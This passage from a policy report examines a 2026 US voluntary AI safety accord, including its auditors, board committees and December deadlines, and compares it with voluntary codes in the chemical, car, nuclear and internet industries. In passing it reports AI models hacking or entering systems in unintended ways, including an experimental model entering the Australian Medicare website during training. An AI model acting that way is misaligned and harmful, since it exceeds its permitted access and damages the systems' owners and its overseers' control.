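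**The internal team.** The nearest established practice is internal audit, which has a fairly settled meaning. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes it as giving independent assurance, reporting directly to the board and being intended to have unrestricted access to internal information. Under the accord, internal auditors do report to the board committee. But the team has no guaranteed access to information, and the managers who run the controls may also run the team that checks them.

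The words "auditor or evaluator" cover two jobs. If Alder, the imaginary developer, hires a laboratory to find out whether its new model can break into a bank, the laboratory is evaluating the model. An auditor would check whether Alder's alarms go off when the model leaves its test environment, and whether anyone responds. The accord describes the auditor's job, but most of the outside groups that developers already use are evaluators.

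Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, and no rule stops the auditor from selling the company other services. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Londono considers this freedom to choose a strength because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But it also lets a company look for a lenient auditor, which a shared standard would make harder.

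**The board committee.** Stock exchanges already require listed companies such as Meta and Nvidia to have an audit committee of independent directors, so those companies could give the new task to their existing committee. How much independence this adds varies. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director.

The accord aims to give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to the board, and no one has to publish them.

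### Who might enforce it

The accord has no penalties and names no enforcer. Trump told reporters that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head it.

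Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs a working group on the accord with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system through which developers will report breaches and similar problems. The leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the first official meeting, on 15 October, did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

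Londono points out that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise. He worries about the lack of limits on the government as much as the lack of sanctions on companies. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether officials would respond to a bad one with a fine or a ban on sales. The Commerce Department had already gone as far as suspending Claude Fable 5 in June without relying on any voluntary promise.

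### The dates set in December

The September text had no deadlines, but task force members set some when they met the six signatories on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting also made the accord more like a negotiated agreement, since officials and companies now shared deadlines.

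Some verbs in the White House's statement are stronger than others. The table relies on quotations from the statement in Reuters and in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes more of the passage on the roadmap than Reuters does.

| Deadline | What the companies will do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "agreed to" (Reuters' paraphrase) |
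| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | "agreed to" (Reuters' paraphrase) |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | "agreed to announce" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | "committed to having in place" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" |

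The commitment on the board committee uses the softest verb. In September the companies had committed without qualification to designating such a committee, but they set no deadline. A company that never designates one will have broken the September promise, but without a deadline the breach has no specific date.

The deadlines also cover only preparation. By 31 December a company must announce when it will build its controls, and the date it announces could be years away. A month later it must have standards for those controls, and a written document could be enough. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, although the signatories also promised to meet regularly and establish shared ones. None of the five deadlines covers the controls themselves, the auditor's first assessment or any report, so a company could meet them all without putting a new control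 into operation.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline, so officials can consider how companies performed when they decide whether to recommend anything stronger. This gives the signatories a reason to meet the dates, and perhaps to do so visibly.

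### What the signatories were already doing

AP reported that companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. The table summarizes the earlier evidence on each signatory, which comes mostly from the Future of Life Institute's survey and index, METR's comparison of frameworks and the government's announcements of testing agreements.

| Company | Outside testing of its models | Internal checks |
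|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement with US government testers since 2024; British government testers | A Responsible Scaling Officer; the board must approve some Risk Reports |
| Google | Agreement with US government testers since May 2026; three private groups | A safety framework, but it is unclear who could halt a release without executives' agreement |
| Meta | Eight private groups | A safety framework |
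| Nvidia | Took part in a shared red-teaming event | A safety framework without capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Agreement with US government testers since 2024; British government testers; METR | A Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders can override |
| xAI | Agreement with US government testers since May 2026 | A safety framework, but no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision on release |

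The promise to set internal standards probably adds the least, because all six companies already had safety frameworks and California's law requires large developers to publish and follow one. The external auditor could add the most, because it would check whether a company's own safeguards work, whereas outsiders have so far tested the models of every company in the table in some way. Nvidia and xAI would probably have to change more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have more of the promised structure.

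### What supporters and critics say

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

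Some signatories were more cautious. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". He also told reporters that the way to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg called it a start too, but also a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident in each company's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

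Londono makes the fullest case for the accord. A company has to show that its processes for reducing risk are sound, and a specialist auditor checks that claim and may find a flaw before it does harm. If something goes wrong anyway, a court can use the record to tell recklessness from an honest accident. Because companies can choose their own methods and auditors, the rules can keep up with the technology.

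This argument is stronger for courts than for the public, because a court can order a company to hand over an audit report. Londono also expects audits to assure the public that companies are taking the greatest care, but the public may never see the reports. He acknowledges other weaknesses. A new developer that hasn't signed has no duty to follow the accord, and smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may eventually govern them.

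Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves while they are racing one another. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that the recent hacking incidents made it unwise to rely so heavily on self-policing, since the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that reducing the risks requires strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. He said the American people were bearing the costs.

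The clearest alternative in Congress was the Senate bill, stalled by the morning of the signing, under which the government would have sent its own auditors. Londono sees the accord's audits as similar to proposals in Congress, but an auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has less reason to report bad news than one that works for the government.

### Compared with the 2023 commitments

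All six signatories except xAI had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. The new text is much narrower than the old one.

| 2023 promise | Counterpart in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Red-team major new models, with outside experts | Partial: companies monitor models, and an outsider assesses the controls, but no clause requires a test of each model |
| Share information on dangers with companies and governments | Partial: companies meet to set standards and best practices |
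| Protect unreleased model weights | None |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | None |
| Watermark AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Publish a report on each significant model | None: reports go to the board committee |
| Research societal risks | None |
| Build AI for public benefit | None |
| No equivalent | A team that checks the controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
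| No equivalent | Controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |

The accord fixes some of the faults in the 2023 promises. In 2023, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. Now each company must hire an outsider and assign a board committee to review its compliance. The December meeting also set deadlines, which the 2023 promises lacked. The old promises about particular models applied only to those above a set level of power, and mostly concerned what happened before or at release. The new controls apply during training, which is when OpenAI's experimental model entered the Australian Medicare website.

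Openness has declined since 2023. Researchers could score the 2023 signatories, at 53 percent, only because the companies published documents about their work. The 2023 text at least included a promise on public reporting, which led to system cards that outsiders could criticise. Researchers who try to score the 2026 accord may find almost no published documents to work from.

The accord also repeats the earlier mistake of using the same promises for very different companies. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same four promises as Anthropic.

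It is also uncertain how long the promises will last. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that, when asked after Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the 16 signatories of the 2023 text explicitly said they would keep to it. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted that companies would prioritize safety less because federal pressure would ease. That pressure returned only after a series of serious incidents. A president's personal signature gives an accord weight while he is in office, but his successor may have little interest in it.

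### How to tell whether the dates are met

As of 5 December 2026, no deadline has passed, so it is too early to judge compliance. For most items, a company's silence after the deadline will not prove a breach, because the company could have hired an auditor without telling anyone. The roadmap is the exception, because the companies agreed to announce it.

| Item | Evidence that a company kept it | Evidence that it missed |
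|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December | The company names the team's head, says whom that person reports to and gives a start date | Staff or officials say that no such team existed on the date |
| External auditor, 31 December | The auditor confirms that it signed a contract by the date, and describes what it will check | The company announces a later hiring date, or hires a group only to test models |
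| Roadmap, 31 December | A public document lists the controls and gives a date for each | No document is public on 1 January, or the document has no timeline |
| Minimum standards, 31 January | The company publishes the standards, or its auditor confirms that they are in force | The company or its auditor describes them as a draft after the date |
| Board committee, 31 January | The company names the members and the date of the meeting | The first meeting is later, which misses the target but does not clearly break the promise |

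## Voluntary codes in the chemical, car and nuclear industries

It may take years to see whether the 2026 accord reduces harm. Chemical companies, carmakers and nuclear operators made comparable promises between 1979 and 1998, so researchers have had time to measure the results. For the chemical industry, researchers could also use official records to estimate how much the promises achieved beyond what would have happened without them.

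Harrison's warning about mixing types of programme applies to these cases. The chemical and nuclear industries wrote their own codes, while the American government's 33/50 programme was an open challenge to companies. Only the carmakers negotiated an agreement with officials, as AI developers have done.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member firms to follow it.

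*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with more than 100 management practices but no figure for how much pollution a company had to cut. Members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a firm could arguably achieve by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke the membership of a persistent offender but had never expelled anyone for neglecting the code. One of its board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and antitrust law was part of the reason for it.

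King and Lenox tested the code with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and product, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

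Firms that were dirtier than usual for their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Once the code was in force, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were confident only that membership had not speeded up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which on its own could have made Responsible Care look very successful.

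King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A poor performer could join to look like everyone else, which would ease outside pressure on it. They also note that members were protecting a shared reputation, which an association can improve by changing public perceptions without reducing pollution. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, later found that this protection worked, since one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its new institution.

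Lenox called the findings "a black eye for the chemical industry", according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But dirtier firms chose to join the code, and they may have found pollution harder to cut with or without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, dealt with this weakness by looking at pressures on a firm's other plants. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining the code becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but nothing directly changes at its plant in Louisiana. This let the researchers separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins.

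An early draft found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, and in some versions of the analysis raised it. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found a larger increase. Plants owned by member firms emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant cut its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of typical reductions.

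The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the code, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched similar plants with each other, the estimate was only 0.66. One plausible reason for the reduction is that an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, so members had more reason to press one another about accidents than about routine emissions.

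### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, adopted part of this idea. According to Quality Digest, its new rules required outside certification of each member's headquarters and plants and made members report performance data for publication on the association's website. Certification became mandatory in 2005.

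*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

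The likely explanation is that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, so a plant could pass while its emissions stayed flat. King has since written more favourably about the programme. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites research by King and others that found members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce the generation of toxic chemicals. That is compatible with the later studies, because such systems can exist at many plants, and help at some, without certification adding anything.

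Members of Responsible Care adopted the code and filed their reports, but the code either had no additional effect on pollution or made it worse, because it set no pollution targets for members to meet. External audits under the 2026 AI accord could have the same weakness if they check only that a company has controls.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the opposite design, with numerical goals and deadlines but no code of practice. It chose 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and aimed to cut the total that factories released or sent away for treatment and disposal by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies set their own targets. By July 1991, according to EPA (1991), more than 200 had promised cuts that averaged 50 percent.

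EPA (1999), the agency's final record of the programme, shows that only 1,294 of the 10,167 eligible companies (13 percent) joined, but these accounted for more than 60 percent of the 1988 releases. National releases fell 40 percent, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 898 million in 1992. Releases reached the goal of a 50 percent cut in 1994, a year early.

Most companies also kept their individual promises. Of the 779 pledges for which the agency could calculate a result, companies met or exceeded 593, or 76 percent. These 779 companies promised cuts totalling 370 million pounds and achieved 507 million. Combined releases from the 186 companies that missed their targets rose by 1 percent between 1990 and 1995.

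The additional effect is much harder to establish, because an early baseline and a treaty made the headline figure look better. The agency measured progress from 1988 but sent its first invitations in March 1991. By the end of 1990, releases had already fallen by 231 million pounds, 28 percent of the whole reduction up to 1995. Another fifth of the reduction came from one solvent, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damages the ozone layer. The United States was phasing it out under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, and banned its production from 1996. Without the two ozone-depleting chemicals on the list, releases still fell by 50 percent from 1988 to 1995.

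Participants cut their releases by 64 percent between 1988 and 1995, and non-participants by 40 percent. The difference is weaker evidence that the programme worked when we compare each group's pace before and after it began. The table gives the average yearly fall, calculated from the agency's totals.

| | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 3.8 points |
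| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.9 points |

Participants were already ahead on cuts before they were invited to join, and non-participants sped up at least as much. The comparison is rough because the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals affected both groups, and companies that had already made the easy cuts would have struggled to go faster. Some non-participants may also have acted because they feared new rules, in which case the comparison would understate the programme's effect.

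Economists disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced pollution. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and found that joining led to a significant decline in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. Vidovic and a different Khanna later argued that this effect disappears after accounting for the general downward trend in releases. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also accounted for trends, but studied a wider range of manufacturers and found that the programme did reduce pollution.

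Researchers then compared individual plants instead of firms, because a company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no such effect among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Releases fell by 46.3 percent at the plants that had made their own commitment and by 42.8 percent at the others.

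The second study's stricter comparison group may have made the programme look weaker than it was, because a plant with no commitment of its own could still have cut releases to help its parent company keep a promise. However, all these studies relied on what factories reported about themselves. In *Toxic Substances*, the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found it difficult to determine whether the reductions in the register were valid.

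The programme had no penalty for refusing to join or dropping out. Officially it offered little more than publicity, certificates and technical advice, and the EPA said participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. But Innes and Sam found that regulators treated participants more leniently afterwards, and that firms joined partly because they expected this.

The register was probably the main reason for companies' high rate of compliance. Reporting was compulsory and public, so anyone could compare a company's pledge with its releases. The same data helped to show that the pledges may have had only a modest additional effect.

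### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean makers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The Commission accepted these promises in place of legislation but said it would consider binding limits if the makers did not keep them.

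The agreement had a number, a date and yearly monitoring. Member states collected official test results for every new car, and the Commission published the averages. New cars had emitted about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995, and in 2008 they emitted about 154:

- promised cut: 186 − 140 = 46 grams
- actual cut: 186 − 154 = 32 grams
- shortfall: 154 − 140 = 14 grams

The industry delivered about 70 percent of the cut it promised (32 of 46 grams of CO2 per kilometre). That figure uses the average for all makers, so it is slightly unfair to the European ones, whose cars did somewhat better than their Japanese and Korean rivals'. But the average was still about 146 grams in 2009, when the Japanese and Korean makers' deadlines expired.

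Monitoring revealed the problem years in advance. By 2004 the average had fallen to about 163 grams, so the industry had made half the promised cut in nine years and had four years left to make the rest. It had been cutting about 2.6 grams a year and would have needed to cut 5.75. But no one had to act on this information. The agreement's main flaw was its collective target, an average for the whole association, which had no power to punish its members. A company that sold heavy, powerful cars broke no promise of its own, and its rivals had little reason to make up the difference.

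Even the 32-gram reduction was not entirely due to the agreement. Diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide than similar petrol cars, rose from under a quarter of sales to about half over the period. Many governments taxed diesel fuel more lightly than petrol, which would have encouraged buyers to switch without any agreement.

In 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target and announced that it would legislate. A regulation adopted in 2009 set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a penalty for missing it. The full penalty is €95 per gram over the target for each car sold, so a manufacturer that sold a million cars averaging five grams over would owe €475 million.

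The average fell to about 120 grams by 2015, a cut of roughly 4.9 grams a year after 2008, which was about twice the pace under the voluntary agreement. Some of the improvement appeared only in the official laboratory test, which carmakers became better at exploiting, and the gap between test results and real driving grew much wider. The regulation clearly produced better compliance than the agreement, but its advantage in actual emissions was smaller.

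### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect one another's plants. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

The scheme put pressure on utilities in several ways. Teams of institute staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities visited each plant roughly every two years, watched operators work and wrote a confidential report. The institute then rated the plant. At a yearly meeting it showed the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities, so those with badly run plants had to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when it set premiums. If this pressure failed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could shut a plant.

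In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His main explanation, reflected in the title, is that the owners believed another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, so each had a strong interest in its neighbours' safety. King and Lenox summarise his other reasons. The group of companies was small, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by sharing what it knew. The NRC also served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies that did not cooperate. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

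The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the scheme needed the regulator. The institute criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure had much more effect while the plant was closed and earning nothing. The institute told the owner's board of directors that the company needed major changes, and the chief executive soon retired.

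Compliance was high, since every utility accepted inspections. American reactors also had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. The institute's contribution to this improvement is harder to determine, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and a plant that runs without interruption makes more money. There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a code at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

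Secrecy adds to the doubt. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected a campaign group's request for safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given the NRC, allowing the NRC to withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes operators franker with inspectors, but it leaves the public unable to judge the inspections. The inspections also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years without the institute or the NRC noticing.

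The institute had several advantages over Responsible Care, including outside inspectors and a financial incentive. The decisive one was probably a regulator that could shut a plant, because without it a stubborn company could have ignored the others.

### How closely AI development resembles these industries

AI developers are like the nuclear utilities in some respects and unlike all these industries in others.

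| | What outsiders can measure | Companies | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Pounds of toxic releases, from a compulsory register | About 1,500 firms in the study of Responsible Care | New equipment every few years |
| Cars | Grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, from a compulsory test | A few large groups sell most cars | A new model every few years |
| Nuclear power | Unplanned shutdowns and other faults, but not the inspection reports | A few dozen utilities | Reactors run for decades |
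| Frontier AI | No agreed measure of danger | 20 signatories in Seoul, six in the 2026 accord | New models within months |

Regulators could set numerical targets in the 33/50 goal and the car agreement because everyone accepted the units, such as grams per kilometre for cars. Severe AI risk has no such unit, so a promise to halve it would mean nothing. Nuclear safety is also hard to measure because serious accidents are too rare to count, but inspectors can track the smaller faults that might lead to one. AI developers could do the same, as OpenAI did when it counted its losses of control during testing. If every developer had to report such events under one definition, outsiders could follow the total as they follow toxic releases.

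There are so few leading AI developers that each could plausibly monitor the others, as the nuclear utilities did. But a small group is not enough, since the carmakers were also few and still missed a shared target. The utilities had a common fear of closure as well. The 2026 incidents may have given AI companies some of that fear, but a developer may gain customers when a rival is forced to stop, which an electric utility could not expect.

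A visit every two years suits a reactor whose design barely changes, but at a leading AI developer that interval would miss several generations of models. Inspectors would have to work inside the company more or less continuously, with access to training runs. Utilities supplied inspectors for each other's reactors, but competing AI developers could hardly do the same, because they would see each other's most valuable secrets.

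## Voluntary codes on the internet

Google, Microsoft and Meta had been making voluntary promises about the internet for years before they signed the White House AI commitments. Two European codes covered hate speech and disinformation, and two American schemes covered online privacy. Outsiders could check some of these promises without inside access, by reporting a post and waiting for an answer or by comparing a company's website with a public list.

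### The hate speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a code of conduct with the European Commission. Their main promise was to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts where necessary. Illegal hate speech means publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group, as each country's criminal law defines it. Instagram, TikTok and others joined later.

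Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes how the Commission checked compliance. About once a year, for roughly six weeks, charities and a few public bodies looked for posts they judged illegal in their own countries. They first reported each post as ordinary users. If the company ignored them, they tried again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", expert groups whose reports are supposed to get faster treatment. The Commission then published the results for each company. According to INACH, a network of anti-hate groups that helped run the exercise, the monitors couldn't see when a moderator looked at a post, so they recorded when the company acted or replied.

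The first seven rounds used one method and the eighth used a new one, so the last row is not comparable with the others.

| Reports sent | Number of reports | Posts removed | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 600 | 28% | 40% |
| March–May 2017 | 2,575 | 59.1% | 51.4% |
| November–December 2017 | 2,982 | 70% | 81.7% |
| November–December 2018 | 4,392 | 71.7% | 88.9% |
| November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 71% | 90.4% |
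| March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 62.5% | 81% |
| March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| November–December 2025 | 3,356 | 60.6% | 57.7% |

The companies missed their target in the first round, as the European Commission's *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016) acknowledged. In the second, the average just passed half, but Twitter reached 39 percent and YouTube 42.6 percent, according to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017). All three tested companies were meeting the target by the Commission's 2018 edition. The 2019 edition was headlined "Fourth evaluation confirms self-regulation works". Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, added that the companies were not "off the hook" and that she could consider further measures if their efforts slowed, according to IAPP's *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content*.

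The companies did get slower at reviewing reports of hate speech. The share they reviewed within 24 hours peaked at 90.4 percent in the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) and had fallen by 26 points two rounds later. But they had promised only to review a majority of reports in that time, so in the Commission's 2022 edition every company was still "on target", including Twitter at 54.3 percent. Of the companies tested, only TikTok got faster. Twitter's decline came before Elon Musk bought the company, five months after that round ended.

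The earlier improvement is good evidence that the companies changed their conduct, but the code was not the only pressure on them. The biggest jump in speed, from 51 to 82 percent, came between the second and third rounds. In June 2017, between those rounds, Germany passed a law that gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million, so the companies needed faster moderation there even without the code.

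Removal rates are harder to interpret because the code set no target for them, and a company that leaves a lawful post online has done nothing wrong. Facebook disputed 12 percent of the reports it received that year, according to the European Commission's 2021 edition. The mix of reports also changed from round to round. In 2019 a single Lithuanian group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 reports. Microsoft, a founding signatory, received no reports in at least five of the first seven rounds, so there is almost no evidence from them about whether it kept its promise.

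### Results outside the test weeks

The companies knew roughly when each round would happen. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew the timing but doubted that it affected their behaviour.

To find out, the monitoring groups ran their own tests. The Latvian Center for Human Rights' *Results of the Monitoring Exercise of online hate speech* (2019) describes the first test that the platforms didn't know about, in which 12 organisations reported 432 posts. Michalon compared the groups' official and unofficial results and found that, with few exceptions, companies removed more posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. According to EU Neighbours, the Commission conceded in 2020 that separate evaluations at other times had shown "divergences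 in performance".

In 2023 the Commission called off the official round while it renegotiated the code, and INACH ran an unofficial one instead. The table compares the removal rates in INACH (2023) with those in the previous official round.

| Platform | Official round, 2022 | INACH's test, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 90.4% | 12% |
| Facebook | 69.1% | 29% |
| Instagram | 58.4% | 25.9% |
| Twitter | 45.4% | 19.3% |

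The comparison exaggerates the gap, because INACH's figures cover only reports from ordinary users, while the official ones include trusted flaggers, whose reports got better results. But excluding the trusted flaggers would have lowered the official average for 2022 only from 64 percent to about 57. The posts, the countries and the year also differed, but the unofficial tests found worse results so consistently that the official figures probably overstated the companies' performance.

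The European Commission endorsed a revised code in January 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The seven largest services that signed must now have an independent audit every year. The Commission concluded in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the platforms had kept their promise to review most reports within 24 hours. It also noted that every tested platform except X, formerly Twitter, considered a significant share of the reports disputed or mistaken. Only 241 of TikTok's 362 reports counted as valid, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

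INACH (2026) published the monitors' own figures for the same six weeks, which show YouTube performing worse. YouTube responded to 20 percent of reports within 24 hours and gave no sign of having reviewed 74 percent. It may have looked at some of those posts and left them up without replying. INACH also found that removal rates and speed had improved considerably since its unofficial test the year before.

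Ordinary users may wait much longer outside the test weeks. The Slovak group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal posts reported through the form that the DSA requires, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Many of its promises, such as investing in products that help people judge doubtful news, were as loose as the Seoul commitment to "invest in" security. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found that signatories used different definitions and had no common indicators for measuring what they had achieved. Companies reported large numbers, such as how many accounts they had removed, but these were often worldwide totals that did not show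 what had happened in any one country.

The stronger version of June 2022 had 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and standard forms for reporting on them. Platforms now had to report every six months, but each company still chose which commitments to accept. Twitter's first report, in early 2023, had so little data that Jourová publicly criticised it. The company left the code that May without penalty but stayed in the hate speech code. The DSA still applied to it, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under that law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, which the disinformation code also covered.

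The most thorough recent assessment is Botan and Meyer's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Their team, from an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the reports from Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers checked each service against eight commitments and looked for outside evidence. Of the 32 grades, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was low on all eight commitments, though the researchers note that its services, Bing and LinkedIn, carry different risks. None of the companies offered full transparency or independent verification.

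These grades mostly reflect how complete and checkable the reports were, so a company that did a lot but reported little would score badly. Botan and Meyer therefore also surveyed 91 experts about whether the measures worked. The survey results are hard to reconcile. The experts rated Meta's support for researchers "excellent", yet the overall conclusion was that platforms' efforts "remain very limited".

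The disinformation code also became part of the DSA. From 1 July 2025, signatories' compliance has been audited independently each year, according to the European Commission. Keeping all the commitments may count as evidence that a large platform is reducing risk as the law requires (EUbusiness, 2025). Several companies reduced their commitments shortly before the change. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking. In an assessment published that June, Botan and Meyer gave Google only two high grades, both for its work on those commitments in early 2024, when it cooperated with fact-checkers and used their findings.

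EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, found in *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories. The network has a financial interest, because platforms pay some fact-checkers for their work. But Google's case is the clearest evidence so far to support the fear that companies withdraw specific promises when those promises are about to gain legal weight.

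### Safe Harbor

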